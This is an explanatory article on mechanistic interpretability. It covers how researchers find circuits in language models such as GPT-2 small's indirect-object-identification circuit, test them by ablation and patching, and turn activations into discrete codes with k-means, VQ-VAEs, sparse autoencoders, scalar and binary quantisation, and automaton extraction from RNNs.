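# Discrete codes, activation clusters and task-specific circuits in neural networks

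## Circuits, activations and how researchers test them

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate results are lists of numbers. An activation is the list that one part of the network outputs for a given input. In a language model, which predicts the next piece of a text, an activation can contain thousands of numbers, and no programmer chose what any of them represents. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out from these numbers what the network is computing.

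Some researchers look for circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out a particular task. Others replace each activation with a discrete code (a symbol from a small fixed set) or use an algorithm to group similar activations into clusters. Both groups want to know whether a network's internal computation differs between tasks. Most of their experiments use small models, from toy networks to models with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

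### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back to it, so the final vector at a position is the sum of the starting vector and every component's contribution. Researchers can therefore isolate one component's contribution and remove it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

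Attention heads and MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons) both write to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at that position and at every earlier one. Better matches get larger weights. The head then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds the result to the stream. A head "attends to" a word when it gives that word a large weight. MLP blocks work on one position at a time. They multiply the vector by a matrix, pass each resulting number through a non-linear function, and multiply by a second matrix. Each number between the two multiplications is a neuron. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and interpretability researchers have studied it more than any other language model. It has about 124 million parameters, a residual stream of 768 numbers, and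 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

Many neurons respond to more than one thing. One neuron may respond to both Korean text and fragments of web code, which have no evident link. The usual explanation is superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied in toy networks in 2022. A space of 768 dimensions has only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can store extra features along those directions if few of those features occur together.

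Three features can fit in a two-dimensional plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is present, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes, so there is no error. When two features are present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1 because they interfere with each other. The plane's two axes cannot line up with all three directions, so anyone who inspects the axes one by one, as researchers inspect individual neurons, sees mixtures of features.

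Sparse autoencoders are networks meant to undo this mixing by rewriting an activation as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. However, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that these features were no better than the raw dimensions of the activation vector for locating specific concepts, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

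### Task, mechanism, circuit

The terms "task", "mechanism" and "circuit" have different meanings in this literature. People define a task through a dataset of inputs and correct outputs. A mechanism is the computation the network performs on an input. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on the task.

A single task may involve several mechanisms. For example, a network could in principle recall small sums from memory and calculate larger ones another way. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out that the standard workflow cannot detect this because it averages importance scores over the whole dataset and returns one circuit, whatever the examples have in common. They tested it on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a dataset that was half addition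 and half a memory exercise about objects in boxes. The workflow returned a single circuit that handled each half about as well as separate circuits did, so a circuit can pass its test and still combine two mechanisms.

### One sentence through GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit in a language model performs a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. The prompt stops just before a name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such prompts from 15 templates and 100 first names. They scored GPT-2 small by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of roughly 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The model preferred the right name 99.3%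 of the time.

They traced this behaviour to 26 of the 144 heads and sorted them into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
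| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11, including 9.0 and 11.2 | final "to" | varies by head |

The computation begins at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record in the residual stream that this name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads produce the same information indirectly. Previous-token heads have already recorded at "went" that the preceding word was "John", and the induction heads match the second "John" to that record.

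The information is now at the second "John", but the model makes its prediction at the final "to". S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject, here John) move it there. Their output at "to" changes the queries of the name movers so that these attend less to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy that name into the output. To test the copying, Wang and colleagues simulated each name mover attending fully to a name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

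Negative name movers also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the loss when the model is wrong. Backup name movers contribute little until researchers disable the regular name movers.

The account covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left every MLP block intact when they tested it. In a separate experiment, they knocked out all the MLP blocks after the first layer, and the model could no longer do the task.

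### Ablation and patching

The tokens an attention head attends to are only a clue to what it does. To test whether a head or other component matters, researchers ablate it. They run the model on a prompt, overwrite the component's output, let the later layers run with the new value, and measure how much the answer changes.

To ablate a component, researchers replace its output with another value. Zero is the simplest choice, but later layers may rely on the component's average output, and Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results. They used mean ablation instead, replacing a head's output with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. This average preserves information the sentences share, such as the fact that the next word should be a name, but removes information about which name occurred twice. Resample ablation replaces the component's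 output with its output on one other prompt.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice of ablation method partly determines what the task is. Under zero ablation, an IOI circuit must include the parts that make the model produce a name at all, while under mean ablation it needs only the parts that choose between names. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports what share of the characters so far are x's. The only information the program uses from one of the transformer's connections is the positions of the characters. The same network and inputs have two correct circuits, one that includes this connection because zeroing it destroys the positions, and one that omits it because resampling it from another input preserves them.

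Redundancy can also hide a component's importance. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. From that result alone, an experimenter would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, explain that when two components do the same job, removing only one looks harmless even though removing both does damage. Researchers are still working on how to find such backups, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses the eight IOI backup heads as ground truth.

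Activation patching is a resample ablation with a carefully chosen source. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one that differs in some crucial detail, stores the activations from both, then repeats one run with a single activation pasted in from the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions. Pasting a corrupted activation into the clean run (noising) tests whether the behaviour depends on that activation. Pasting a clean activation into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. If two heads are redundant, noising one changes nothing, while denoising either may restore the answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, that results also vary with the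 performance measure and the kind of corruption.

Wang and colleagues used patching to find out what information the S-inhibition heads pass on. They suspected two clues, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, so they replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both clues were wrong. Both clues affected the logit difference, and position had the larger effect. The difference fell from a baseline of 3.55 to 1.77 with only the name wrong, to −0.99 with only the position wrong, and to −3.16 with both wrong. With both wrong, "John" scored higher than "Mary" by almost as much as it had scored lower at baseline.

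A refinement called path patching sends the replaced activation only along chosen routes and holds the other heads at their clean values. Wang and colleagues used it to work backward from the logits to the name movers, then to the S-inhibition heads, and so on toward the input.

### Scoring a circuit

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. The usual measure is faithfulness:

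f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the performance measure, M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the "empty circuit", the model with everything ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and a score of 1 means it matches the full model's performance.

Suppose the full model's logit for "Mary" is 3.5 higher than its logit for the other name. The ablation uses activations from a prompt in which the two names have swapped roles, so the empty circuit reproduces that prompt's answer and scores −3.5. If the circuit scores 3.0, then f = (3.0 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 6.5 / 7.0 = 0.93. If the replacement activations instead come from a prompt with three unrelated names, the empty circuit scores about 0 because neither candidate has the higher logit, and a circuit that still scored 3.0 would get f = 3.0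 / 3.5 = 0.86. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for the IOI circuit without subtracting an empty circuit's score. Their circuit's logit difference was 0.46, or 13%, below the model's 3.56.

The score can exceed 1 because some components reduce the logit difference. Leaving the negative name movers out of the circuit might raise its logit difference to 4.2, which gives a score of 7.7 / 7.0 = 1.10. The circuit would then be a less complete description of what the model does, despite its higher score. The score falls below 0 when the circuit does worse than the empty circuit.

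Miller and colleagues re-tested the IOI circuit by ablating the connections between heads, at the token positions the circuit specifies, instead of the heads themselves, and the median score rose well above 100%. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. An average near 87% therefore depends on the test method as well as the circuit, and it describes many individual prompts poorly.

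A circuit can also score high on faithfulness while missing components. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without backup or negative name movers and found it about as faithful as the full circuit. They therefore added a test of completeness, which checks whether removing the same heads from the circuit and the model degrades both similarly. The IOI circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made the circuit and model differ by as much as 3.09, most of the original 3.56.

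### Automating the search

Patching requires a separate run of the model for every item tested. That is practical for the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, but a circuit also has edges, the connections through which one component feeds a later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in the same model.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), an algorithm that tests the edges in a model's graph one at a time. Starting with the full graph, ACDC works from the output toward the input. It replaces each edge's signal with the value from a corrupted prompt and measures how far the output probabilities drift from those of the full model. If the replacement adds less drift than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. On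 a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The method is less dependable than that result suggests, because its output changes a good deal with the choice of measure and corrupted prompts, and it tends to miss negative name movers, whose removal improves the score.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching each edge instead of measuring it by experiment. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) computes an attribution score for each edge by multiplying the difference between its corrupted and clean activations by the gradient, which is the rate at which the performance measure changes as that activation changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield the scores for all edges. EAP then keeps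 the edges with the largest absolute scores. Averaged over three tasks, it recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC did. But its estimates are poor, explaining only about a quarter of the variation in true patching effects (R² = 0.27) in a small model that completes Python documentation. EAP evidently still ranks edges well enough to be useful, and Syed and colleagues suggest running it first and then running ACDC on the remaining edges.

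EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, can detect important edges that EAP misses because their gradient is zero at the clean input. Suppose performance rises steadily by one point as an activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If the clean value is 3 and the corrupted value is 0, patching lowers performance by one point. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. Hanna and colleagues instead average the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs, usually five. If the activation moves in step with the blend, it takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The gradient is 1 at the first value and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2. Multiplying by the distance of 3 gives a score of 0.6, which is closer to the true effect of 1.

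In GPT-2 small, the repair made a large difference on subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were useless until they contained 1,000 edges. It did not help much on IOI, where circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while those from exact patching soon passed 0.8. Mueller and colleagues compared methods on four models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, and measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes so that the result did not depend on a single cut-off. EAP-IG performed best on average. Exact patching did not always perform best even where it was practical to run, perhaps because they ran it on fewer examples, and perhaps because the effect of removing one edge does not perfectly predict the effect of removing thousands. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same two procedures to estimate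 effects, but with a modified gradient.

### Why discrete codes

All these quantities are continuous. In GPT-2 small, a residual-stream activation is a list of 768 numbers and an edge-by-edge attribution profile is a list of 32,491, and two different prompts almost never produce the same list. To say that a head "did the same thing" on both prompts, a researcher has to choose and justify a similarity measure and a cut-off.

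With discrete codes, a researcher doesn't have to judge whether two activations are similar enough to count as the same. If head 8.6 receives code 17 on two sentences, the codes match. The researcher can count how often code 17 appears on IOI prompts and how often elsewhere, compare two heads or two tasks by their counts, and read every sentence that received the code to see what those sentences share. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, identify the heads of a circuit largely by this kind of counting, without ablating anything. A code discards some of the information in an activation, and what it discards depends on how an algorithm learns to assign codes.

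## How an activation becomes a discrete code

The simplest way to turn activations into codes is k-means, a clustering algorithm much older than language models. The researcher chooses a number K, and the algorithm looks for K vectors, together called the codebook, that lie close to the activations. An activation h receives the code of its nearest vector:

c(h) = argmin_k ‖h − e_k‖²

Here e_k is the k-th codebook vector, ‖·‖² is the squared distance, and argmin picks the k that makes this distance smallest. K-means tries to minimise the total squared distance over all activations:

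L = Σ_i ‖h_i − e_c(h_i)‖²

K-means assigns every activation to its nearest vector, then moves each vector to the mean of the activations assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

Suppose a codebook has four vectors in the plane, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), numbered 1 to 4. The activation (0.9, 0.3) gets code 1 because its squared distance to vector 1 is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10, while its squared distances to the others are 1.30, 3.70 and 2.50. The activations (0.8, −0.2) and (1.0, 0.2) also get code 1, so the three can't be told apart from their codes alone. Vector 1 then moves to their mean, (0.9, 0.1), which reduces their total squared error from 0.22 to 0.16.

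K-means gives every coordinate the same weight, so a coordinate that varies a lot can dominate the codes even if later layers don't use it.

### Learning the code with a VQ-VAE

A vector-quantised variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE, learns a transformation of the input along with the codebook. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced it for images, video and speech. An encoder network turns the input x into a vector z_e(x), the nearest codebook vector e replaces z_e(x), and a decoder network is trained to reconstruct x from e alone.

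A small change in the encoder's output usually leaves the nearest vector the same, so the gradient through the replacement step is zero and the encoder learns nothing. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient at the decoder's input to the encoder's output. Suppose the encoder outputs (0.9, 0.3), the decoder receives (1, 0), and the reconstruction would improve if the second coordinate were larger. Training then increases the second coordinate of the encoder's output, and the code changes from 1 to 2 once that coordinate exceeds the first.

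The copied gradient is slightly wrong for the encoder's output (0.9, 0.3) because it was computed at the codebook vector (1, 0). *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) calls such gradients biased but effective. Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* that the error shrinks as the encoder's output gets closer to its codebook vector.

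With squared error as the measure of reconstruction, the full loss is:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖sg[z_e(x)] − e‖² + β‖z_e(x) − sg[e]‖²

x̂ is the decoder's reconstruction, and sg ("stop gradient") marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. The reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², trains the encoder and decoder but not the codebook, because the copied gradient bypasses it. The codebook loss therefore pulls the chosen vector toward the encoder's output. The commitment loss, weighted by β, pulls the encoder's output toward the vector, which stops the outputs from growing without limit while the codebook lags behind. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2.0 made little difference. In the example, the codebook loss is 0.10 and the commitment loss 0.025.

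Some implementations drop the codebook loss and set each codebook vector to a moving average of the encoder outputs assigned to it. This amounts to running k-means on a stream of small batches.

Van den Oord and colleagues compressed speech recordings into sequences of discrete codes 64 times shorter than the waveform, using a codebook of 512. The reconstructions kept the words but changed the intonation, although the network was trained without word or phoneme labels. Interpretability researchers hope that codes for a language model's activations will similarly keep the computation and drop incidental detail. But the loss rewards only reconstruction and doesn't depend on what the language model does with an activation.

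Two projects have applied VQ-VAEs to the activations of an already trained language model, whereas other researchers train codebooks into the model itself. *Can quantised autoencoders find and interpret circuits in language models?* took the residual stream of GPT-2 small at the last token of 1,000 prompts, half of them IOI prompts, and gave each layer one code, so each prompt became a sequence of 13 codes. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) used models the size of GPT-3 Small (about 125 million parameters) and compressed the activations much further. One of their codes can summarise the activations from every layer except the last, at every position in a prompt.

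### The largest feature of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder can also supply a code. It approximates an activation h as a sum of dictionary vectors v_j, each multiplied by a number z_j that measures how active feature j is. O'Neill and Bui train theirs on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads with this loss:

L = ‖h − Σ_j z_j v_j‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

The second part charges for every unit of feature activity, so training settles on a few active features and leaves the rest near zero. (A common alternative, TopK, keeps the k largest features, sets all others to zero and needs no penalty.) The result is still a list of continuous numbers, and O'Neill and Bui reduce it to a single code by taking the largest:

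c = argmax_j z_j

A head output with features (0.9, 0.85, 0) gets code 1, which omits the second feature even though it is almost as strong as the first. An output with features (0.9, 0, 0) gets the same code, despite having only the first feature. An output with features (0.85, 0.9, 0) gets code 2, although it hardly differs from the first output.

This loss matters because activations often combine several things. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The activation for the combined picture was close to the sum of the other two. An argmax code for that sum would keep only the elephant or only the ball.

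A VQ-VAE with one code per activation has the same limit, but it is trained under that limit. Its decoder receives only the code, so whatever the code omits raises the loss, and the codebook can include an entry for "elephant with ball" if the combination is common. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activation from all its active features. The argmax is applied after training, so the autoencoder can't learn to compensate for what the argmax discards. O'Neill and Bui also average each head's output over all token positions before encoding it, so their codes don't explicitly record where in the sentence a head was active.

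### How much a code can carry

A bit is the amount of information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers. A choice among K codes carries at most log₂ K bits, which is 5 bits for 32 codes and 9 bits for 512. By comparison, a residual-stream activation in GPT-2 small takes up 24,576 bits when stored as 768 numbers of 32 bits each.

Much of that may be redundant for a given question. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested this with 1,024 different arrays of 84,480 activation values each, so identifying an array took only 10 bits. They paired these arrays with a second set of activations, varied how strongly the two were related, and measured how much the code for one revealed about the code for the other. These estimates ranked the strengths of the relation correctly at every codebook size they tried, and approached the true values as the codebook grew.

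A codebook of K codes reaches its limit of log₂ K bits per activation only if all the codes are used equally often. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) measures the shortfall by perplexity, the exponential of the entropy of code use, which can be read as the effective number of codes. If four codes cover 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of activations, the perplexity is about 2.6, and each code carries 1.36 bits on average instead of 2.

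When an activation carries several independent properties, a single codebook needs a separate code for every combination of their values. Suppose the activation represents a two-digit number, with ten possible values for each digit. A single codebook needs 100 codes to distinguish every case. Two codebooks used side by side need ten codes each, 20 in total, and still give 100 combinations. In general, as Fang and colleagues explain, side-by-side codebooks of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on give n₁ × n₂ × … combinations while storing only n₁ + n₂ + … vectors.

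The paired codes are also easier to interpret. A researcher has 20 meanings to work out instead of 100, and can see from the codes that 37 and 39 share a tens digit, which the unrelated symbols of a single codebook would not show. But side-by-side codebooks can only place their combinations on a grid, while a single codebook can put its 100 vectors anywhere. Fang and colleagues show that the best single codebook therefore never has a larger squared error than the best side-by-side arrangement with the same number of combinations. The two codebooks will also separate the digits only if the tens digit affects one part of the vector and the units digit another, or if an encoder learns to arrange them that way.

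### Unused codes

VQ-VAE training often leaves much of the codebook unused, a failure known as codebook collapse. *Scaling the Codebook Size of VQGAN to 100,000* (2024) reports that one image model used only 11.2% of its 16,384 codes.

*Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to changes in the encoder during training. Each update moves the encoder's outputs for all inputs, but only the codebook vectors chosen in the current batch move with them. In the four-vector example, suppose the encoder's outputs sit exactly on the four vectors, and an update then shifts every output by (1, 1) before the codebook changes. The output at (0, −1) moves to (1, 0) and gets code 1. The output at (−1, 0) moves to (0, 1) and gets code 2. The outputs that already had codes 1 and 2 keep them, so codes 3 and 4 have no activations left. Their vectors then receive no updates, and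 the codes stay unused unless the outputs happen to drift back.

Starting with well-placed codebook vectors does not prevent codes from falling out of use. *NSVQ* (2026) describes an experiment that first trained an autoencoder without codes until it stopped improving, then used k-means to place the codebook vectors. The share of codes in use still fell once VQ-VAE training began. K-means run directly on stored activations avoids this problem because the activations stay fixed.

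The most direct remedy is to reset codes that have gone unused for some time. The training procedure moves an unused code's vector to a recent encoder output, where activations are likely to be assigned to it again. In *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, periodic resets of this kind improved reconstruction. The researcher who ran the GPT-2 small experiment found them useful enough to prefer a VQ-VAE over simpler alternatives.

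Ustaomeroglu and colleagues combine resets with two additional losses. One penalises codebook vectors for lying along similar lines, so that the codes stay distinct. The other is an entropy term. It converts the squared distances from the encoder's output r to all the codebook vectors into probabilities, and rewards an even spread:

p_k = exp(−α‖r − e_k‖²) / Σ_j exp(−α‖r − e_j‖²)

L_ent = Σ_k p_k log p_k

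With α = 1, the activation (0.9, 0.3) gives probabilities of about 0.70, 0.21, 0.02 and 0.06. Lowering L_ent makes these more equal, which gives rarely used codes a better chance of being chosen. But because the term applies to each activation separately, it also pushes encoder outputs toward the boundaries between codes, where a small change can alter the assignment.

Finite scalar quantisation (FSQ) avoids the problem by having no learned codebook. Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, have the encoder output a short vector, usually with fewer than ten numbers, squeeze each number into a fixed range and round it:

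ẑ = round(f(z)), for example with f(z) = ⌊L/2⌋ tanh(z)

Finite scalar quantization (FSQ) passes each of an activation's d numbers through a tanh function and rounds it to one of L values, which gives L^d possible codes. With L = 3, the values are −1, 0 and 1, so three numbers give 27 codes. For example, (0.9, 0.3) becomes (0.72, 0.29) after the tanh function and (1, 0) after rounding. Because the grid of codes is fixed, there are no code vectors that must be updated to match the encoder's changing outputs. In an image generator with about 1,000 codes, FSQ used all of them and an ordinary VQ-VAE codebook used 81%, with almost no difference in image quality.

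A codebook can use all its codes and still carry no information about the activations, as would happen if a procedure assigned activations to four codes at random. Fang and colleagues prove that a codebook with the smallest possible squared error uses all its codes, under mild conditions, but that the reverse does not hold. They also find that recent VQ-VAE methods reconstruct images better than grids with the same number of codes. Mentzer and colleagues had found the opposite for codebooks above roughly 1,000 entries, probably because older training methods left many codes unused. Nearly all of this evidence comes from images, and interpretability researchers mostly use much smaller codebooks, which usually collapse less severely.

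### Codebook size sets the granularity

The researcher chooses K, which determines how finely the codes can divide activations. Two codes can at best separate IOI prompts from other text. Several hundred could separate IOI prompts by sentence template or by the order of the names, even if the model handles them all the same way. If every activation had its own code, reconstruction would be perfect, but the codes would group nothing. The researcher cannot choose K by minimizing reconstruction error, because a larger codebook can always match or beat a smaller one.

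The GPT-2 small experiment had this problem. In an early version, six codes covered the IOI prompts at the final layer. To test whether these codes marked real differences between prompts, the author used a simple classifier to predict each prompt's code from a numerical summary of its text. It was right 40% of the time. The author considered that better than chance, but one code covered over 40% of the IOI prompts, so guessing that code every time would have done about as well. The author then cut the codebook to 32 entries and replaced the unrelated comparison texts with near-copies of the IOI prompts in which a third name appears. With so few codes and such similar prompts, the VQ-VAE would have to use its codes to represent the difference of interest.

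Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used 64 codes for the activation of one token at one layer and up to 1,024 for all the activations of a prompt. Larger codebooks helped until the VQ-VAE became too small to use them or the data had no more structure to capture. Most sparse autoencoders have many more features than the vectors they compress have dimensions, but O'Neill and Bui gave theirs only 200 features for vectors of 768 dimensions. They wanted a few features broad enough to show which computations two sets of prompts share.

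None of these sizes is inherently correct. If two tasks have different codes at K = 1,024 but the same codes at K = 32, the experiment does not show whether the model processes them differently. A finding is more convincing if it holds across a range of sizes.

### Binary codes

An argmax code keeps only the strongest feature, whereas a binary code records whether each feature is on or off and discards only its strength, so (0.9, 0.85, 0) becomes (1, 1, 0). N features allow up to 2^N binary codes, but a researcher can interpret the features one at a time.

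Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, wanted to fix a weakness of ordinary sparse autoencoders, whose features often match their labels only when they are strongly active. One feature in SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, responded to Python documentation at high strengths and to all sorts of other text at low ones. Their binary version removes the strengths:

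x̂ = W_dec Binarise[TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)] + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and Binarise turns every positive number into 1 and every other number into 0. Binarise has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, in its place. Most of the experiments use transcoders, which have the same structure but predict an MLP block's output from its input.

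To measure interpretability, they had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then judge from the explanation alone whether the feature was active on a highlighted word. They scored the judgments by F1, which penalizes both false alarms and misses and equals 1 when there are none. In SmolLM2-1.7B, binary features averaged 0.880 and continuous ones 0.779. When the language model judged whole passages instead, the scores were 0.839 and 0.670.

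Despite this gain, replacing the original MLP block in SmolLM2-135M with the binary transcoder damaged the model's next-token predictions more than replacing it with the continuous one did. Binary training also produced features that were almost always on. In one layer of the same model, the most frequent binary feature was active on more than half of all tokens and had no discernible meaning, while no continuous feature was active on more than 10%. When Quirke and colleagues weighted features by how often they were active, the binary ones often scored below the continuous ones. They suspect that the information once held in weak activations had moved into these almost constant features. Binary sparse autoencoders trained with Adam, the standard optimisation method, also left almost all of their features unused.

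The evidence on the larger model is more favourable to binary features, which stayed ahead even after weighting, at 0.801 against 0.658 on highlighted words, but that result comes from a single training run. The scores also make the features look better than they are. One binary feature with perfect scores had the explanation "the verb 'search' or its variants", yet it stayed off for several uses of the word in the same passages that had activated it. Random comparison passages seldom contain "search", so the test was unlikely to detect these misses. Quirke and colleagues conclude that they "cannot recommend binary sparse coders for most purposes".

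Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, tried to prevent constant features through the loss. Their autoencoder turns an activation h into bits with a step function, b = step(hW_in), and reconstructs it as ĥ = bW_out plus an offset. The loss for a batch of 512 activations is:

L = mean ‖h − ĥ‖ − α_e Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i + α_c Σ_i≠j |cov(b_i, b_j)|

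p_i is the share of the batch in which bit i is on. The entropy part charges 0.50 for a bit that is on half the time and only 0.07 for one that is on 1% of the time. The covariance part charges for bits that tend to switch together. A bit that is almost always on also costs close to nothing, so Cho and colleagues interpret each bit by how far it departs from its usual value, which makes the rare "off" the informative event for such a bit.

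They compared the method with several sparse autoencoders on Llama 3.2 models with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The table gives the number of features active often enough to study, their average interpretability score (the share of held-out examples that a language model judged to fit the explanation) and the reconstruction error.

| Model, layer | Active features: binary / TopK | Score: binary / TopK | Error: binary / TopK |
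|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 3,012 / 3,531 | 0.422 / 0.439 | 0.004 / 0.002 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 4,675 / 3,179 | 0.370 / 0.450 | 0.006 / 0.004 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 5,464 / 3,417 | 0.360 / 0.440 | 0.010 / 0.008 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 6,120 / 2,702 | 0.324 / 0.389 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 9,308 / 3,234 | 0.308 / 0.402 | 0.07 / 0.05 |

The binary autoencoder found more features in four of the five cases, but its features scored lower and its reconstructions were worse in all five. Cho and colleagues see no significant difference in reconstruction, which is hard to accept for layer 14, where a sparse autoencoder trained with the ordinary sparsity penalty had an error of 0.00003, less than a thousandth of the binary autoencoder's. They attribute the lower scores to complex features that are hard to put into words, and report that the binary autoencoder has both more features and a higher average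 score once they remove some low-scoring features. But removing the worst features would raise any method's average.

Some of the additional features may be pieces of a single continuous one. The redness of a colour, for example, cannot fit into one bit, so a binary autoencoder has to spread it over several. Cho and colleagues tested a compromise that gives each feature a group of bits and decodes the group as one number. At layer 11, using four bits per feature instead of one cut the reconstruction error from 0.0110 to 0.0066. The number of active features fell from 5,464 to 2,841, below the 3,417 of the TopK autoencoder. At least part of the binary autoencoder's higher feature count therefore came from splitting continuous features. Quirke and colleagues suggest mixing binary and continuous features in one dictionary, since some concepts are either present or absent and others vary by degree.

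## Recovering automata and programs from hidden states

In the early 1990s, long before language models, researchers were already turning activations into discrete states. They worked with small recurrent neural networks (RNNs) and with problems whose exact solution they knew. An RNN reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a single vector, the hidden state, as its memory. At each step it computes a new hidden state h_t from the previous one and the next symbol x_t:

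h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

A finite automaton works the same way, but has a finite number of states. It consists of a start state, a table giving the next state for every combination of state and input symbol, and an output for each state. A parity checker, which reports whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, needs two states, "even" and "odd". Reading a 1 switches between them, and reading a 0 changes nothing. A set of strings is a regular language if some finite automaton can recognise it.

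### The clustering hypothesis

Every RNN on a real computer is trivially a finite automaton, because its memory has a fixed size. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) puts the number of states at 2^(kD) for a hidden state of D numbers with k bits each. For 100 numbers of 32 bits, that is 2^3,200. The clustering hypothesis is the much stronger claim that when an RNN learns a regular language, its hidden states tend to form clusters that match the states of the smallest automaton for that language (Marzouk, *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, 2020).

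In the smallest automaton for a task, two strings lead to the same state exactly when adding the same continuation to both, including an empty one, always gives them the same correct answer. For parity, "0" and "11" lead to the same state because both contain an even number of 1s, so their parities will still match after any continuation. The strings "1" and "11" lead to different states because their parities already differ.

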